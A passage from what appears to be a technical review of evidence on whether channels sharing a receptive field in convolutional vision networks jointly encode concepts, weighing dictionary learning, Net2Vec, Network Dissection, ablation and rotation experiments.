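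Some mixed4b features respond only to animals on the left or right side of the picture. If this holds up, the position vectors in mixed4b carry information about where a patch lies as well as what it shows. The number of active features can't be used to estimate how many concepts a patch contains, because Bozoukov fixed it at 32 for every vector. Bozoukov gives examples of specialisation but doesn't compare the features with single channels.

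### Later layers and other networks

Bozoukov cites a report by Gorton on mixed5b, one of the last layers of InceptionV1. According to Bozoukov, Gorton found interpretable features in polysemantic channels and traced a connection between features in mixed5a and mixed5b.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 and found that an average of 36 features were active in the first convolution, and 33, 62, 73 and 126 in the four stages after it. The rising counts suggest that later vectors contain more concepts, but the number of available directions grew eightfold from the first of the four stages to the last, so the share that was active roughly halved. They don't state whether they counted features at single positions or over whole images, and the channel numbers they give are those of a standard ResNet-50, not a ResNet-18.

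Their main interest was in adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to make mistakes. In the last stage, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the code from 126 to 351, even though the picture looks the same to a person. A code is therefore not simply a list of what is visible in a patch.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, after retraining it to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. Sharma took all 49 position vectors per image from the final stage and decomposed their 768 channels into 8,192 features. The reconstruction explained 99.8% of the variance, but Sharma doesn't report how many features were active per vector. A code that uses many features at once can easily reconstruct its input well, so this figure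 alone doesn't show that the code was sparse.

Sharma examined eight features chosen for being easy to interpret, including features for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to one part alone. The landing-gear feature, for example, sometimes responded to engines, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from images of Boeing 737s.

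Sharma calls such features polysemantic, but Zhang and colleagues would say this depends on the vocabulary. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so the examples that activate a feature form a concept of the network, even if people have no word for it. "The underside of a Boeing 737" might describe Sharma's feature better than "landing gear". Their point about labels is reasonable, but it makes the claim that a feature has one meaning as hard to refute as it was for clusters.

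### Does the network use the directions?

The main objection to such dictionaries is that they can contain interpretable directions that the network never uses. NMF and sparse autoencoders learn only to reconstruct activations, regardless of how later layers use them.

Suppose the toy layer has one channel for windows and another for road, and later layers read each channel separately. If windows and road often appear in the same patch, a sparse autoencoder with a spare direction will learn their combination, because doing so lowers the penalty from 6 to 4.24. A person who sees the patches that activate this direction might call it "street front". The label would be accurate, but the network would not use "street front" as a single concept.

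One way to check for this problem is to compare a dictionary with directions that the network certainly uses. The final layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class. These weights define a direction, and the class score depends on how far the activations point that way. Fel and colleagues found the dictionary direction closest to each class direction and averaged the similarities, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Top-K autoencoders scored about 0.17 on a ConvNeXt, whatever the size of the dictionary, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on ResNet-50. For comparison, 32,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.09.

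A good dictionary of parts could score about as low as the ResNet-50 dictionaries did, because a class such as "rabbit" may combine many concepts, such as ears, fur and paws. If ten perpendicular directions contribute equally to a class, each has a similarity of only 1/√10, or 0.32, with the class direction. The archetypal autoencoders scored up to 0.56 on the ConvNeXt and 0.62 on ResNet-50, but perhaps partly because averages of real activations tend to point towards whole classes.

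Instability between training runs is another warning sign. When Fel and colleagues trained a Top-K autoencoder repeatedly on the same activations, changing only the random seed, the best-matching directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.54. Two variants of NMF scored about 0.93 but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. These figures come from DINOv2, a vision transformer, so they may not carry over to convolutional networks. Still, if a dictionary changes this much with the random seed, it's hard to argue that the network relies on every direction in it.

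The most direct reply is to change a feature and observe the output. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a feature's interpretation needs support from such interventions as well as from the images that activate it most. Sharma carried out two kinds on the aircraft classifier. Blurring part of the image tests whether the place matters, and setting a feature to zero tests whether the direction matters. The table shows the average fall in the score (logit) of the correct class, with a random patch or feature as the control:

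| Intervention | Chosen patch or feature | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Remove the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Remove the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 |

Blurring the larger block changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. Removing a single feature never changed the class. The features mark places that matter to the prediction, but removing any one of them hardly affects it.

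Sharma's explanation, that the network distributes its evidence over many features and positions, is plausible. The comparison between blurring and removal is also uneven, because blurring a region disturbs every feature there. Removing a feature at one position has a small effect partly because the classifier averages over the 49 positions after this stage, giving each only 1/49 of the weight. Removing a feature everywhere had about 14 times the effect of removing it at its strongest position. If the effect is roughly proportional to the activation removed, the feature must be active at 14 or more positions on average, which is a lot for something like landing gear.

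The result is also compatible with the objection, because removing a direction that the network barely uses would have little effect. Removing groups of related features would help distinguish the two explanations. If the evidence is distributed, removing all the landing-gear features should lower the score far more than removing an equally large random group of comparably active features.

Another reply is to decompose the effects of activations instead of the activations themselves. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, did this throughout ResNet-50. In its simplest form, the contribution of a unit is

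contribution = activation × ∂y/∂(activation)

where y is the score of the predicted class. An activation of 5 with a derivative of 0 contributes nothing, however clearly the unit responds to a wheel. For most of their analysis, Melander and colleagues used a more robust version that averages the derivative over several steps between a baseline and the actual image. They added up each channel's contributions over all positions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the totals from 50,000 images.

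The resulting groups of channels matched image classes better than single channels did. They also matched better than groups based on activations, especially in the middle layers. Part of this advantage over activations is expected, because contributions depend on which class the network predicted. The interventions are stronger evidence. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels identified from the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Across classes, disabling a class required removing fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

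This supports the claim that the network uses combinations of channels, but it doesn't show that the channels work together at one position. Summing over positions, like pooling, discards the information about which channels contributed at the same position. To test position vectors, the same method would have to decompose the contributions at each position separately.

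## Comparing joint codes with single channels

The claim that neurons jointly encode concepts depends on how the best combination of channels compares with the best single channel for the same concept. Wang and colleagues found that clusters performed better than single channels for vehicle parts, but they fitted each cluster to one class of vehicle. Other researchers have made similar comparisons using hundreds of concepts, human judges, and random combinations of channels.

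### What makes a comparison fair

Joint codes and single channels should be compared on the same network, layer and images. The final score should come from new images, because combinations of channels overfit more easily than single channels. A weighted sum of 256 channels has 256 adjustable weights and a threshold, so it can fit almost any labelling of up to 257 vectors, even a random one. If it is fitted to 20 wheel patches and 20 other patches, a perfect score on those 40 patches would not show that the channels jointly encode wheels.

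The comparison should also include equal numbers of candidate joint codes and single channels. Testing on new images removes the advantage a larger set gets from chance, but the larger set is still more likely to contain a good detector.

The scoring method can also favour one side. Scoring each candidate only on the images that activate it most can make a mixture of channels seem purer than it is. A fixed activation threshold can give single channels lower scores than they deserve.

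It also matters how a combination outperforms single channels. Suppose channel A responds to table lamps and channel B to ceiling lamps. "A or B" finds more lamps than either channel does, even though each channel has a clear meaning on its own. If channel C responds to dog noses and metal poles, and channel D only to poles, "C unless D" detects noses. In the two-channel toy layer, detecting a wheel requires channel 1 and channel 2 together. All three combinations meet the definition of a joint code. But the hypothesis suggests that the meaning of one channel's activity depends on the others, which is true only of the "unless" and "and" combinations.

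### How many filters an object class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for "grandmother cells", filters that respond to every member of a class and to nothing else. They point out that the ten images that activate a filter most strongly can't show that it is a grandmother cell, because even if all ten show cats, the filter may not respond to most other cats. They therefore scored filters by average precision, which also takes into account the class members a filter misses.

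They used the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has 256 filters on a 6 × 6 grid. The images were objects cropped from PASCAL photographs, in 20 classes. For each filter, they kept only the highest activation on the grid. They then did the following for each class:

1. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters.
2. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
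3. They trained new classifiers on only the top filter, the top two, the top three, the top five, and so on.
4. They noted how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the full classifier's average precision.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
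| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

Further training on PASCAL lowered the medians to 5 and 35. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a few classes have something like a grandmother cell, but that most of the code is distributed.

The exact counts may be too high, since ranking filters by weight doesn't necessarily find the smallest sufficient set. The 50% mark is also easier to reach for common classes, because a detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the class's share of the images. People are the most common objects in PASCAL, which may partly explain why one filter is enough for them.

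A bigger problem is that the counts are for object classes, which are not concepts in a single patch. If wheels, windscreens and headlights each had their own channel, a car classifier would still need several channels. The counts therefore show that classes are distributed over channels, but not that parts are.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most useful filters for each class and found little overlap between classes, which they take as further evidence of a distributed code. The comparison adds little evidence for that. Choosing 50 of 256 filters for each of 20 classes forces pairs of classes to share at least 15% of their filters on average, and random choice would give 19.5%. Low overlap would also fit a layer whose filters specialise in certain classes.

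Another of their experiments leaves open whether it matters which channels are active together at one position. On whole PASCAL photographs, a linear classifier had a mean average precision of 65.6% with the entire grid and 62.5% with only each filter's maximum, which doesn't show which filters were active at the same place. This small loss doesn't settle the question because a linear classifier adds up a separate contribution from every unit. Even with the whole grid, it can't give extra weight to two channels being active at the same position.

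### One filter against a weighted combination

The most extensive supervised comparison is *Net2Vec*, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. It uses Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 labelled images that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled for *Network Dissection*. Its 1,197 concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and many are outlined in the images.

Fong and Vedaldi set two tasks, mainly for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In segmentation, a detector has to mark the pixels that belong to a concept. A filter marks a position if its activation there is among its highest 0.5% over all images and positions. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector and the label share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The single-filter detector is whichever filter scores best on the training images. The combination marks a position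 if

Σ w(k) · m(k) > 0

where m(k) is 1 if filter k exceeds its threshold there and 0 otherwise, and training sets the weights w(k).

In classification, the detector predicts whether an image contains the concept. It receives each filter's average activation over the grid and adds a fitted constant. The final scores for both tasks come from separate validation images.

The combinations did better on average in every layer. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination at least equalled the single filter:

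| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

The combinations did worse than single filters mostly on concepts with few training images or very small objects. Of the 133 concepts on which they did worse in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, so overfitting is a plausible explanation. The gain from combining filters was two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting an image's accompanying sound.

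Many concepts needed only a few filters. In conv5, segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Filters were also shared between concepts; about 15% of those in conv1 were each the best single filter for segmenting at least 20 concepts.

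The comparison puts single filters at a disadvantage in two ways. The first is the fixed segmentation threshold, which lets each filter mark only 0.5% of all positions. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour labels, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. Even a filter that marked only that colour could have an IoU of at most about 0.5 / 9.1 = 0.055. A combination can mark more area by using more filters, although it would need at least 19 to cover the average colour completely. This probably partly explains why combinations gain so much for colours and need so many filters to do so. Choosing each filter's threshold on the training images would remove this limit.

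The other weakness is in classification, where the single filter is the one with the largest weight in the full combination. That filter may not be the best one to use alone.

The segmentation formula also limits what kind of joint code the test can find. It has no constant term, so if two filters both have positive weights, either one is enough to mark a position. If neither has a positive weight, the two together can't mark it. The formula can therefore express "A or B" and "A unless C", but never "A only if B is active too", so it would fail on the toy layer's wheels. On average, only 256 × 0.005 ≈ 1.3 of conv5's 256 filters exceed their threshold at a given position, although the active ones may cluster in the same places. Classification can express "and", but it averages over positions, so the two filters may be active in different parts of the image.

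*Net2Vec* provides strong evidence that several filters together detect most labelled concepts better than a single filter does, but much less evidence that filters form a conjunction at one position.

### Which features people recognise

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested which features make sense to people. They recruited 560 participants online for three experiments and analysed data from the 393 who passed the practice trials and attention checks. Each participant completed 40 trials, all with channels or all with directions. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the feature and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two further images also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

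Colin and colleagues used 80 channels across 43 layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations for those images with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct with channels | Correct with directions | p-value |
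|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: basic task | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 0.04 |
| II: similar categories on both sides | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% | < 0.001 |
| III: synthetic images added | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% | 0.01 |

According to the statistical models, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6, 2.5 and 1.5 times as high with directions as with single channels. Assuming that participants guessed whenever they did not recognise the feature, they recognised 58% of the channels and 67% of the directions in the first experiment, and 52% of the channels and 70% of the directions in the second.

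In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose weak images from categories similar to those of the strong ones, as far as possible. Otherwise, participants could solve some trials without knowing what the feature is, such as when all the strong images show fish and all the weak ones show monkeys. The advantage of directions was larger than in the first experiment, but not significantly. In all three experiments, it grew with the depth of the layer.

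However, the selection was not quite equal, because each direction was the most dominant of ten candidates, while each channel was the only candidate. A dominant direction probably has more examples that look alike, which would make the task easier. It would be fairer to use the same rule for channels and choose the most dominant of ten.

The study also addresses a narrower question than the joint claim. Colin and colleagues describe their measure as a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without knowing what the images have in common. The measure doesn't show whether a combination of channels detects a particular concept better than a single channel does. The researchers also decomposed data with one row per image instead of one per position. The results are good evidence that fitted directions are somewhat easier to recognise than typical channels,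 but channels did well too.

### The case for single channels

Zhou and colleagues used occlusion to measure receptive fields in the scene network. They also showed online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked them to name what the images had in common. In every layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 141 detected objects, although the network had learned only from scene labels such as "bedroom".

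Training seems to produce dedicated channels for the objects most useful for the task. Zhou and colleagues measured how often each object was the most informative one for recognising a scene. This measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of channels that detected the object. How often the object appeared in the images had a correlation of only 0.54 with the number of channels.

These channels don't correspond neatly to whole concepts. Six channels detected lamps, each a different type, and nine detected people at different sizes or in different activities. Combining the six would detect "lamp" better than any one of them, but the combination would be an "or" of channels that each have a clear meaning. The workers also saw only the images that activated each channel most strongly, a limitation that Agrawal and colleagues criticised.

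*Network Dissection* replaced the workers' themes with Broden's labels. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, using the same top 0.5% threshold. This IoU cutoff is low, since an overlap of about 8% is enough when the channel and the label cover equal areas. They measure a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one such channel.

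In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tripled the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. This produced many more unique detectors but hardly changed scene-recognition accuracy. Increasing the channels further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more detectors. One would expect this plateau if some concepts had previously shared channels for lack of space. But extra channels also give training more chances to produce a match with one of Broden's labels, so the result doesn't establish superposition.

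### Rotating the channels

To test whether channels are special, Bau and colleagues compared them with random mixtures of channels. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied the vector of channel activations at each position by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix. Each of the 256 new axes is a weighted mixture of all the channels. A concept that had its own channel before the rotation is spread over all the new axes, with a typical weight of 1/√256, or 1/16, on each.

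Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so clustering would give the same groups before and after. Network Dissection scores each axis separately, and the number of unique detectors it identified fell by 80% after rotation. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the longer study, the number also dropped clearly across ten repetitions on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

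The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could reverse it. The longer study retrained the upper layers of a scene network to test whether a network can also learn from rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without it.

This comparison is fair in that it uses the same images, threshold and score for both sides, with 256 candidates each. It shows that channels match human labels much better than random directions do. But the claim that neurons jointly encode concepts is about the best direction for each concept. A direction fitted to "wheel" can beat every channel even if nearly all random directions do worse than the channels.

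### Why random directions can look meaningful

The rotation result appears to contradict *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that various methods of analysing units can't distinguish individual high-level units from random combinations of them. The paper suggested that the space of activations, rather than the individual units, contains the semantic information.

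The two results can both be true because they use different evidence. The earlier experiment, as *Net2Vec* describes it, judged directions by the patches that activate them most. Network Dissection scores a much larger part of each channel's activity. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a 13 × 13 grid, so the top 0.5% of a channel's activations over 60,000 images is about 50,000 positions, whereas a person who judges a channel by its strongest images sees only a few dozen images.

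A direction that mixes two concepts can appear to detect only one when we look at its highest-scoring patches. Suppose a direction gives a weight of 0.8 to a channel for heads and 0.6 to a channel for grass, and both channels range from 0 to 10. Grass alone can score at most 6, so every patch that scores above 6 must contain a head. A person who looks at the strongest patches would therefore call this a head detector. But with a cut-off of 4, patches of grass alone also qualify if the grass channel's activation exceeds about 6.7.

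In the longer dissection study, one combination of channels looked like a consistent head detector in the patches that activated it most strongly, but its IoU over the full dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

The two papers also partly agree. An upper layer can use rotated activations just as well as the original ones, which supports the view of Szegedy and colleagues that the information lies in the whole space. The rotation result also shows that single channels match human labels better than most directions in that space. Later results for fitted combinations of channels suggest that single channels are often not the best match.

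### Controls that separate a joint pattern from its parts

Random directions show how well a mixture of channels performs without fitting. An untrained network shows how much of that performance comes from the architecture and the images. Bau and colleagues include an AlexNet with random weights among their networks, and a similar control would be useful for fitted combinations. Random filters still pass on information about colours and edges, so a weighted sum of 256 of them may well detect "green" better than any one of them does. If fitted combinations beat the best channel by as much in an untrained network as in a trained one, the gain is not evidence of what training has encoded. This comparison is a proposal, as are the shuffling tests that follow.

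Shuffling each channel's values across samples keeps every channel's range, average and share of zeros, but breaks the link between channels. If the activations form a table with one row per position vector, one would permute each column separately. In the toy layer, equal numbers of wheels (3, 3), windows (3, 0) and road patches (0, 3) would turn into these vectors:

| Vector | Share before | Share after |
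|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| (3, 0) | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| (0, 3) | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/9 |

A clustering algorithm would still find perfectly tight groups in the shuffled data, so tight clusters alone are poor evidence that the channels form joint patterns. Showing that they do requires finding combinations that occur more or less often than after shuffling.

To test a detector for a labelled concept, it is better to shuffle each channel's values separately within the wheels and within the non-wheels. Each channel then separates the two groups as well as before. The wheels stay at (3, 3), but a quarter of the non-wheels now become (3, 3) by chance. A detector that requires both channels still finds every wheel, but its precision falls from 1.00 to 0.67, while a single channel's precision stays at 0.50. The detector's total gain over a single channel is 0.50, of which 0.17 comes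 from having two separate pieces of evidence and 0.33 from the way the channels vary together.

In real data, one would compare the best channel with the best combination before and after the shuffle, refitting the weights each time. If the combination's advantage over the best channel were just as large after the shuffle, the channels would be contributing separate evidence, and the joint pattern would add nothing to the detector.

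Agrawal and colleagues used a different shuffle, which moved the position vectors to random places on the grid but kept all the channels at each position together. This preserves the joint patterns but removes their spatial arrangement, so it tests whether location matters, not whether the code is joint.

### What ablation adds

All of these comparisons test whether an analyst can read a concept from the activations. Ablation sets some activations to zero and measures what changes, to test whether the network uses them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines which properties of a unit predict how much it contributes to accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) concludes that units show which visual concepts are important for recognising each type of scene.

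Removing one channel at a time can mislead, however, because the effect depends on how the next layer combines the channels. Suppose a wheel activates two channels at 3 each, and a unit in the next layer uses them in one of three ways. The table shows how much of the unit's response disappears:

| Response of the next unit | Remove channel 1 | Remove channel 2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| And: ReLU(a + b − 3) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
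| Sum: a + b | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Or: max(a, b) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each channel seems unimportant in the "or" case, although the unit depends entirely on the pair. In the "and" case, each channel seems fully responsible for activating the unit, although neither can activate it alone. When researchers switched off a snow channel, accuracy on ski resorts fell. This therefore shows that the network used the channel, but not that the channel encoded snow by itself.

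In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed a ResNet-50 channel that responds mainly to cats' eyes, which reduced accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives.

Ji and colleagues are mainly concerned that descriptions of channels are usually guesses based on the images that activate them. These descriptions also assume that every channel has a clear function, but some channels may be redundant. To test a description, they have an image generator produce pictures of the described concept and measure how many raise the channel's activation into its usual top 1%. For one channel in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" passed with 98% of its pictures, while a description of small round whiskers reached only 26%.

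On a ResNet-50, their descriptions averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. However, they calculated the 86% after discarding descriptions that scored below the initial mean, which raises the average of any set of unequal scores. Without the verification step, their method reached 73%. An earlier step that leaves out channels without a clear preference raises even that figure.

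This test changes the image, not the network. It can expose a wrong description, but it can't show that the network uses the channel. A picture of a curly coat usually also shows a dog, so even a high score doesn't prove that the coat, rather than the dog, activates the channel.

Colin and colleagues compared channels with directions by ablating each feature on the 300 images that activated it most and measuring the fall in the network's output score. Removing directions lowered the score significantly more than removing channels, except in the first of the network's four groups of layers, and the difference grew with depth.

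Part of this difference is expected. Ten directions together approximate the layer's activations for those images, so a dominant direction accounts for a large share of those activations. A single channel out of hundreds usually accounts for much less. A fairer control would remove the same amount of activation along other directions.

Among ablations, removing a group of channels comes closest to testing for a joint code. Melander and colleagues did this for classes such as "black widow", but a group can matter to a class without its members working together. To test whether they do, one could remove each channel alone, the whole group, and random groups of the same size and activity. If the effect of removing the whole group differs from the sum of the individual effects, the channels interact somewhere in the network. To test for interaction at a shared position, one would remove two channels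 only where the concept appears, and compare the effect with that of removing one there and the other at a different position.

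## Deeper layers and larger receptive fields

Researchers can say what several channels encode together at one position only if that position corresponds to a particular thing in the image. It usually does in VGG-16's pool3, where receptive fields are 44 pixels wide. At pool5 they are 212 pixels wide, almost as wide as the image, and in the last layer of ResNet-50 they are wider than the image. Units at one position in these layers still share a receptive field, but it is too large to isolate something like a wheel or a window.

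Larger patches can threaten the one-concept claim in two ways. A patch may contain several objects, and the vector may also carry information about surroundings and location, so that a pattern labelled "wheel" actually represents "wheel on a road". Larger patches can also threaten the sufficiency claim. A concept may spread over neighbouring positions, and if the classifier averages over positions, training puts little pressure on the network to keep a feature where it occurred. The joint claim is the least at risk, because channels can form a joint code for almost any content, including a mixture.

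### Several objects in one patch

In a photograph of a car whose wheels are 40 pixels wide and 130 pixels apart from centre to centre, a pool3 patch can contain at most one wheel. A pool5 patch centred between the wheels contains both, along with the doors and some of the road, so "wheel" is at best part of what the position vector encodes there.

Crowding could also damage the joint codes. In the idealised model of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the number of features a layer can reliably represent at once grows with the square root of the number of channels. VGG-16 has 256 channels at pool3 and 512 at pool5, so this number grows by a factor of about 1.4, while the area of the patch grows by a factor of 23. If pool5 represented its patches in as much detail as pool3 does, its codes would interfere badly. But a layer can avoid this by discarding detail or giving the edges of the patch little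 weight, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that deep layers fail.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) counted the concepts that networks use for a class. They split 50 images of the class into segments with similar activations, then grouped similar segments into concepts. In VGG-16 and two other networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the layers, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background.

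The result shows that late activations fall into broad groups, such as object and background. This is doubtful support for the one-concept claim, because one group can contain many objects. In the tow truck example, the background concept covers roads, trees, people and the car on the hook. Kowal and colleagues also chose the number of segments with the silhouette method, which measures how well separated the groups are and can't be applied to a single group. Each image therefore presumably yields at least two segments, even if its late position vectors hardly differ.

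### Concepts that spread over neighbouring positions

Two horizontal neighbours at pool5 share 85% of their patches, so a wheel can activate several adjacent positions. Each position vector might contain the full code for the wheel, in which case one vector is enough and only the wheel's exact location is unclear. Or each vector might encode only a fragment, such as an arc of the tyre, and then the sufficiency claim is false. A heat map of the responses can't distinguish the two cases, because several neighbouring positions respond in both.

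Every convolution in VGG-16 has a 3 × 3 kernel, so each unit in the next layer takes nine position vectors as input, and training never requires any one of them to be complete. Most blocks of ResNet-50 start with a 1 × 1 convolution, whose units each take a single position vector as input, so anything such a unit detects must be present in that vector. This makes the sufficiency claim more plausible for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, but doesn't establish it, because the 3 × 3 convolution that follows can still combine fragments of a wheel from several vectors.

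Long and colleagues measured how much a single position vector reveals about a part. For each labelled keypoint, such as a cat's left eye, they took the one vector whose patch centre was nearest and trained linear classifiers to name the keypoint. These are the average accuracies over 20 kinds of object, for a network with an input of 227 × 227 pixels:

| Layer | Patch width in pixels | Accuracy |
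|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 20% |
| conv2 | 51 | 47% |
| conv3 | 99 | 54% |
| conv4 | 131 | 56% |
| conv5 | 163 | 54% |

SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing image patches, reached 51% at its best size. A single vector therefore contains a good deal of information about the part at its centre, even at conv5, where the patch covers about half of the input's area. But none of the convolutional classifiers had access to neighbouring vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much information a single vector lacks.

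For the harder task of finding keypoints in an image, Long and colleagues concatenated the nine vectors of a 3 × 3 block at conv5 into one vector of 2,304 numbers. This choice doesn't show that a single position's vector is too little, because that would require comparing one-vector and nine-vector detectors on the same task and images.

### Context in the vector

A position vector in a deep layer can describe a part together with its surroundings. In the network of concepts that Kowal and colleagues drew for VGG-16's tow trucks, a wheel concept and an asphalt concept in the eighth convolutional layer both contribute to a concept in the ninth that shows a wheel on the road. The patches are 60 pixels wide in the eighth layer and 76 in the ninth, so even a small increase in width can leave room for context. This is a single example with labels chosen by the researchers, so it can't show how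 common such mixtures are.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, studied context by fitting a separate list of channel weights for each image. For a photograph with an outlined cat, they looked for weights v(k) that make

m(p) = σ( Σ v(k) · a(k, p) )

large on the cat and small elsewhere. Here a(k, p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They call such a list of weights a local concept embedding, or LoCE. They computed LoCEs for six networks, including the convolutional classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet and the convolutional object detector YOLOv5. Their main dataset, MS COCO, provided 3,212 outlined regions covering 19 concepts.

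LoCEs from similar scenes were similar. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for the closest matches to a cat next to a monitor, they mostly found other cats near monitors or laptops. A search for matches to a person with a surfboard found other surfers and water sports.

The weights have to separate the cat from its background, so they would depend on the background even if the cat's position vectors didn't. Differences in the weights therefore don't show that the position vectors on the cat contain information about the monitor. Suppose a layer has one channel each for cats, monitors and sofas, and a cat always produces (3, 0, 0). Next to a monitor, good weights would be (1, −1, 0), and next to a sofa (1, 0, −1). The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is only 0.5, although the cat's position vector is the same in both images. To test whether the position vectors contain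 context, one would have to compare the vectors of similar cats in front of different backgrounds.

The LoCEs provide better evidence that one concept can have several codes. In YOLOv5, the LoCEs for cars formed groups of near, middle-distance and far cars. In the classifiers, only near and middle-distance cars formed groups. Patch size would help explain this, because a near car fills many patches, each showing a door or a wheel, while a distant car fits into one. Averages of the LoCEs within such groups marked objects about as well as *Net2Vec*'s single list of weights per concept, or slightly better. Averages over all LoCEs of a concept did worse than *Net2Vec*. However, the group averages had an advantage because the comparison uses the group that best matches each image.

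These results are consistent with the claim that neurons sharing a receptive field jointly encode concepts, but they are evidence against the assumption that each concept has one direction in a layer. A detector for "car" may need several directions, just as the vehicle clusters needed separate groups for front and side views of wheels.

### Location in the vector

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examined location using concept activation vectors. Such a vector contains the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with a concept from images without it. It has one weight for each channel at each position, or 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 weights in the last group of layers of ResNet-50. These weights can be split into 49 smaller vectors, one for each position, and the norm of each shows how much the classifier relies on that position.

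The researchers used photographs and synthetic images. Each synthetic image had four coloured shapes on a canvas 256 pixels wide. They trained some concept vectors on shapes that could appear anywhere and others on shapes that appeared only on the left or only on the right. They couldn't move the objects in the photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. They repeated the training 30 times per concept with different comparison images and averaged the resulting lengths.

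When the concept could appear anywhere, the average lengths were about the same at all positions. When it appeared only on one side, the lengths were large there and close to zero elsewhere. This is largely expected, because a classifier learns little from positions where the concept never appears. The result shows that the grid as a whole records location, but not that a single position vector does, since the classifier could use different weights at each position. The padding experiments by Islam and colleagues are more relevant to whether a single vector records location, because they used the same small filters at every position to predict it.

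Nicolson and colleagues also tested whether a concept's location affects the network's output. They trained networks on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and measured how often a small step along a concept vector raised the class score. The vectors for stripes and triangles on the left raised it for most images of the class, while the vectors for the same concepts on the right often did no better than vectors for random images. These networks had to learn location to solve their task, so the result mainly shows that the test can detect dependence on location. For photographs, they give examples where the same concept had opposite effects in the middle and at the edges, including one for the class "anemone fish", but they don't say how often this happens.

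### Classifiers that average over positions

ResNet-50 and many other classifiers end by averaging each channel over the whole grid. With N positions, the score of a class is

score = b + Σₖ w(k) · (1/N) Σₚ a(k, p) = b + (1/N) Σₚ ( Σₖ w(k) · a(k, p) )

where w(k) is the class's weight for channel k and b is a constant. According to the second form, the classifier applies the same weighted combination of channels to every position vector and averages the results. In this sense it does use a joint code at each position.

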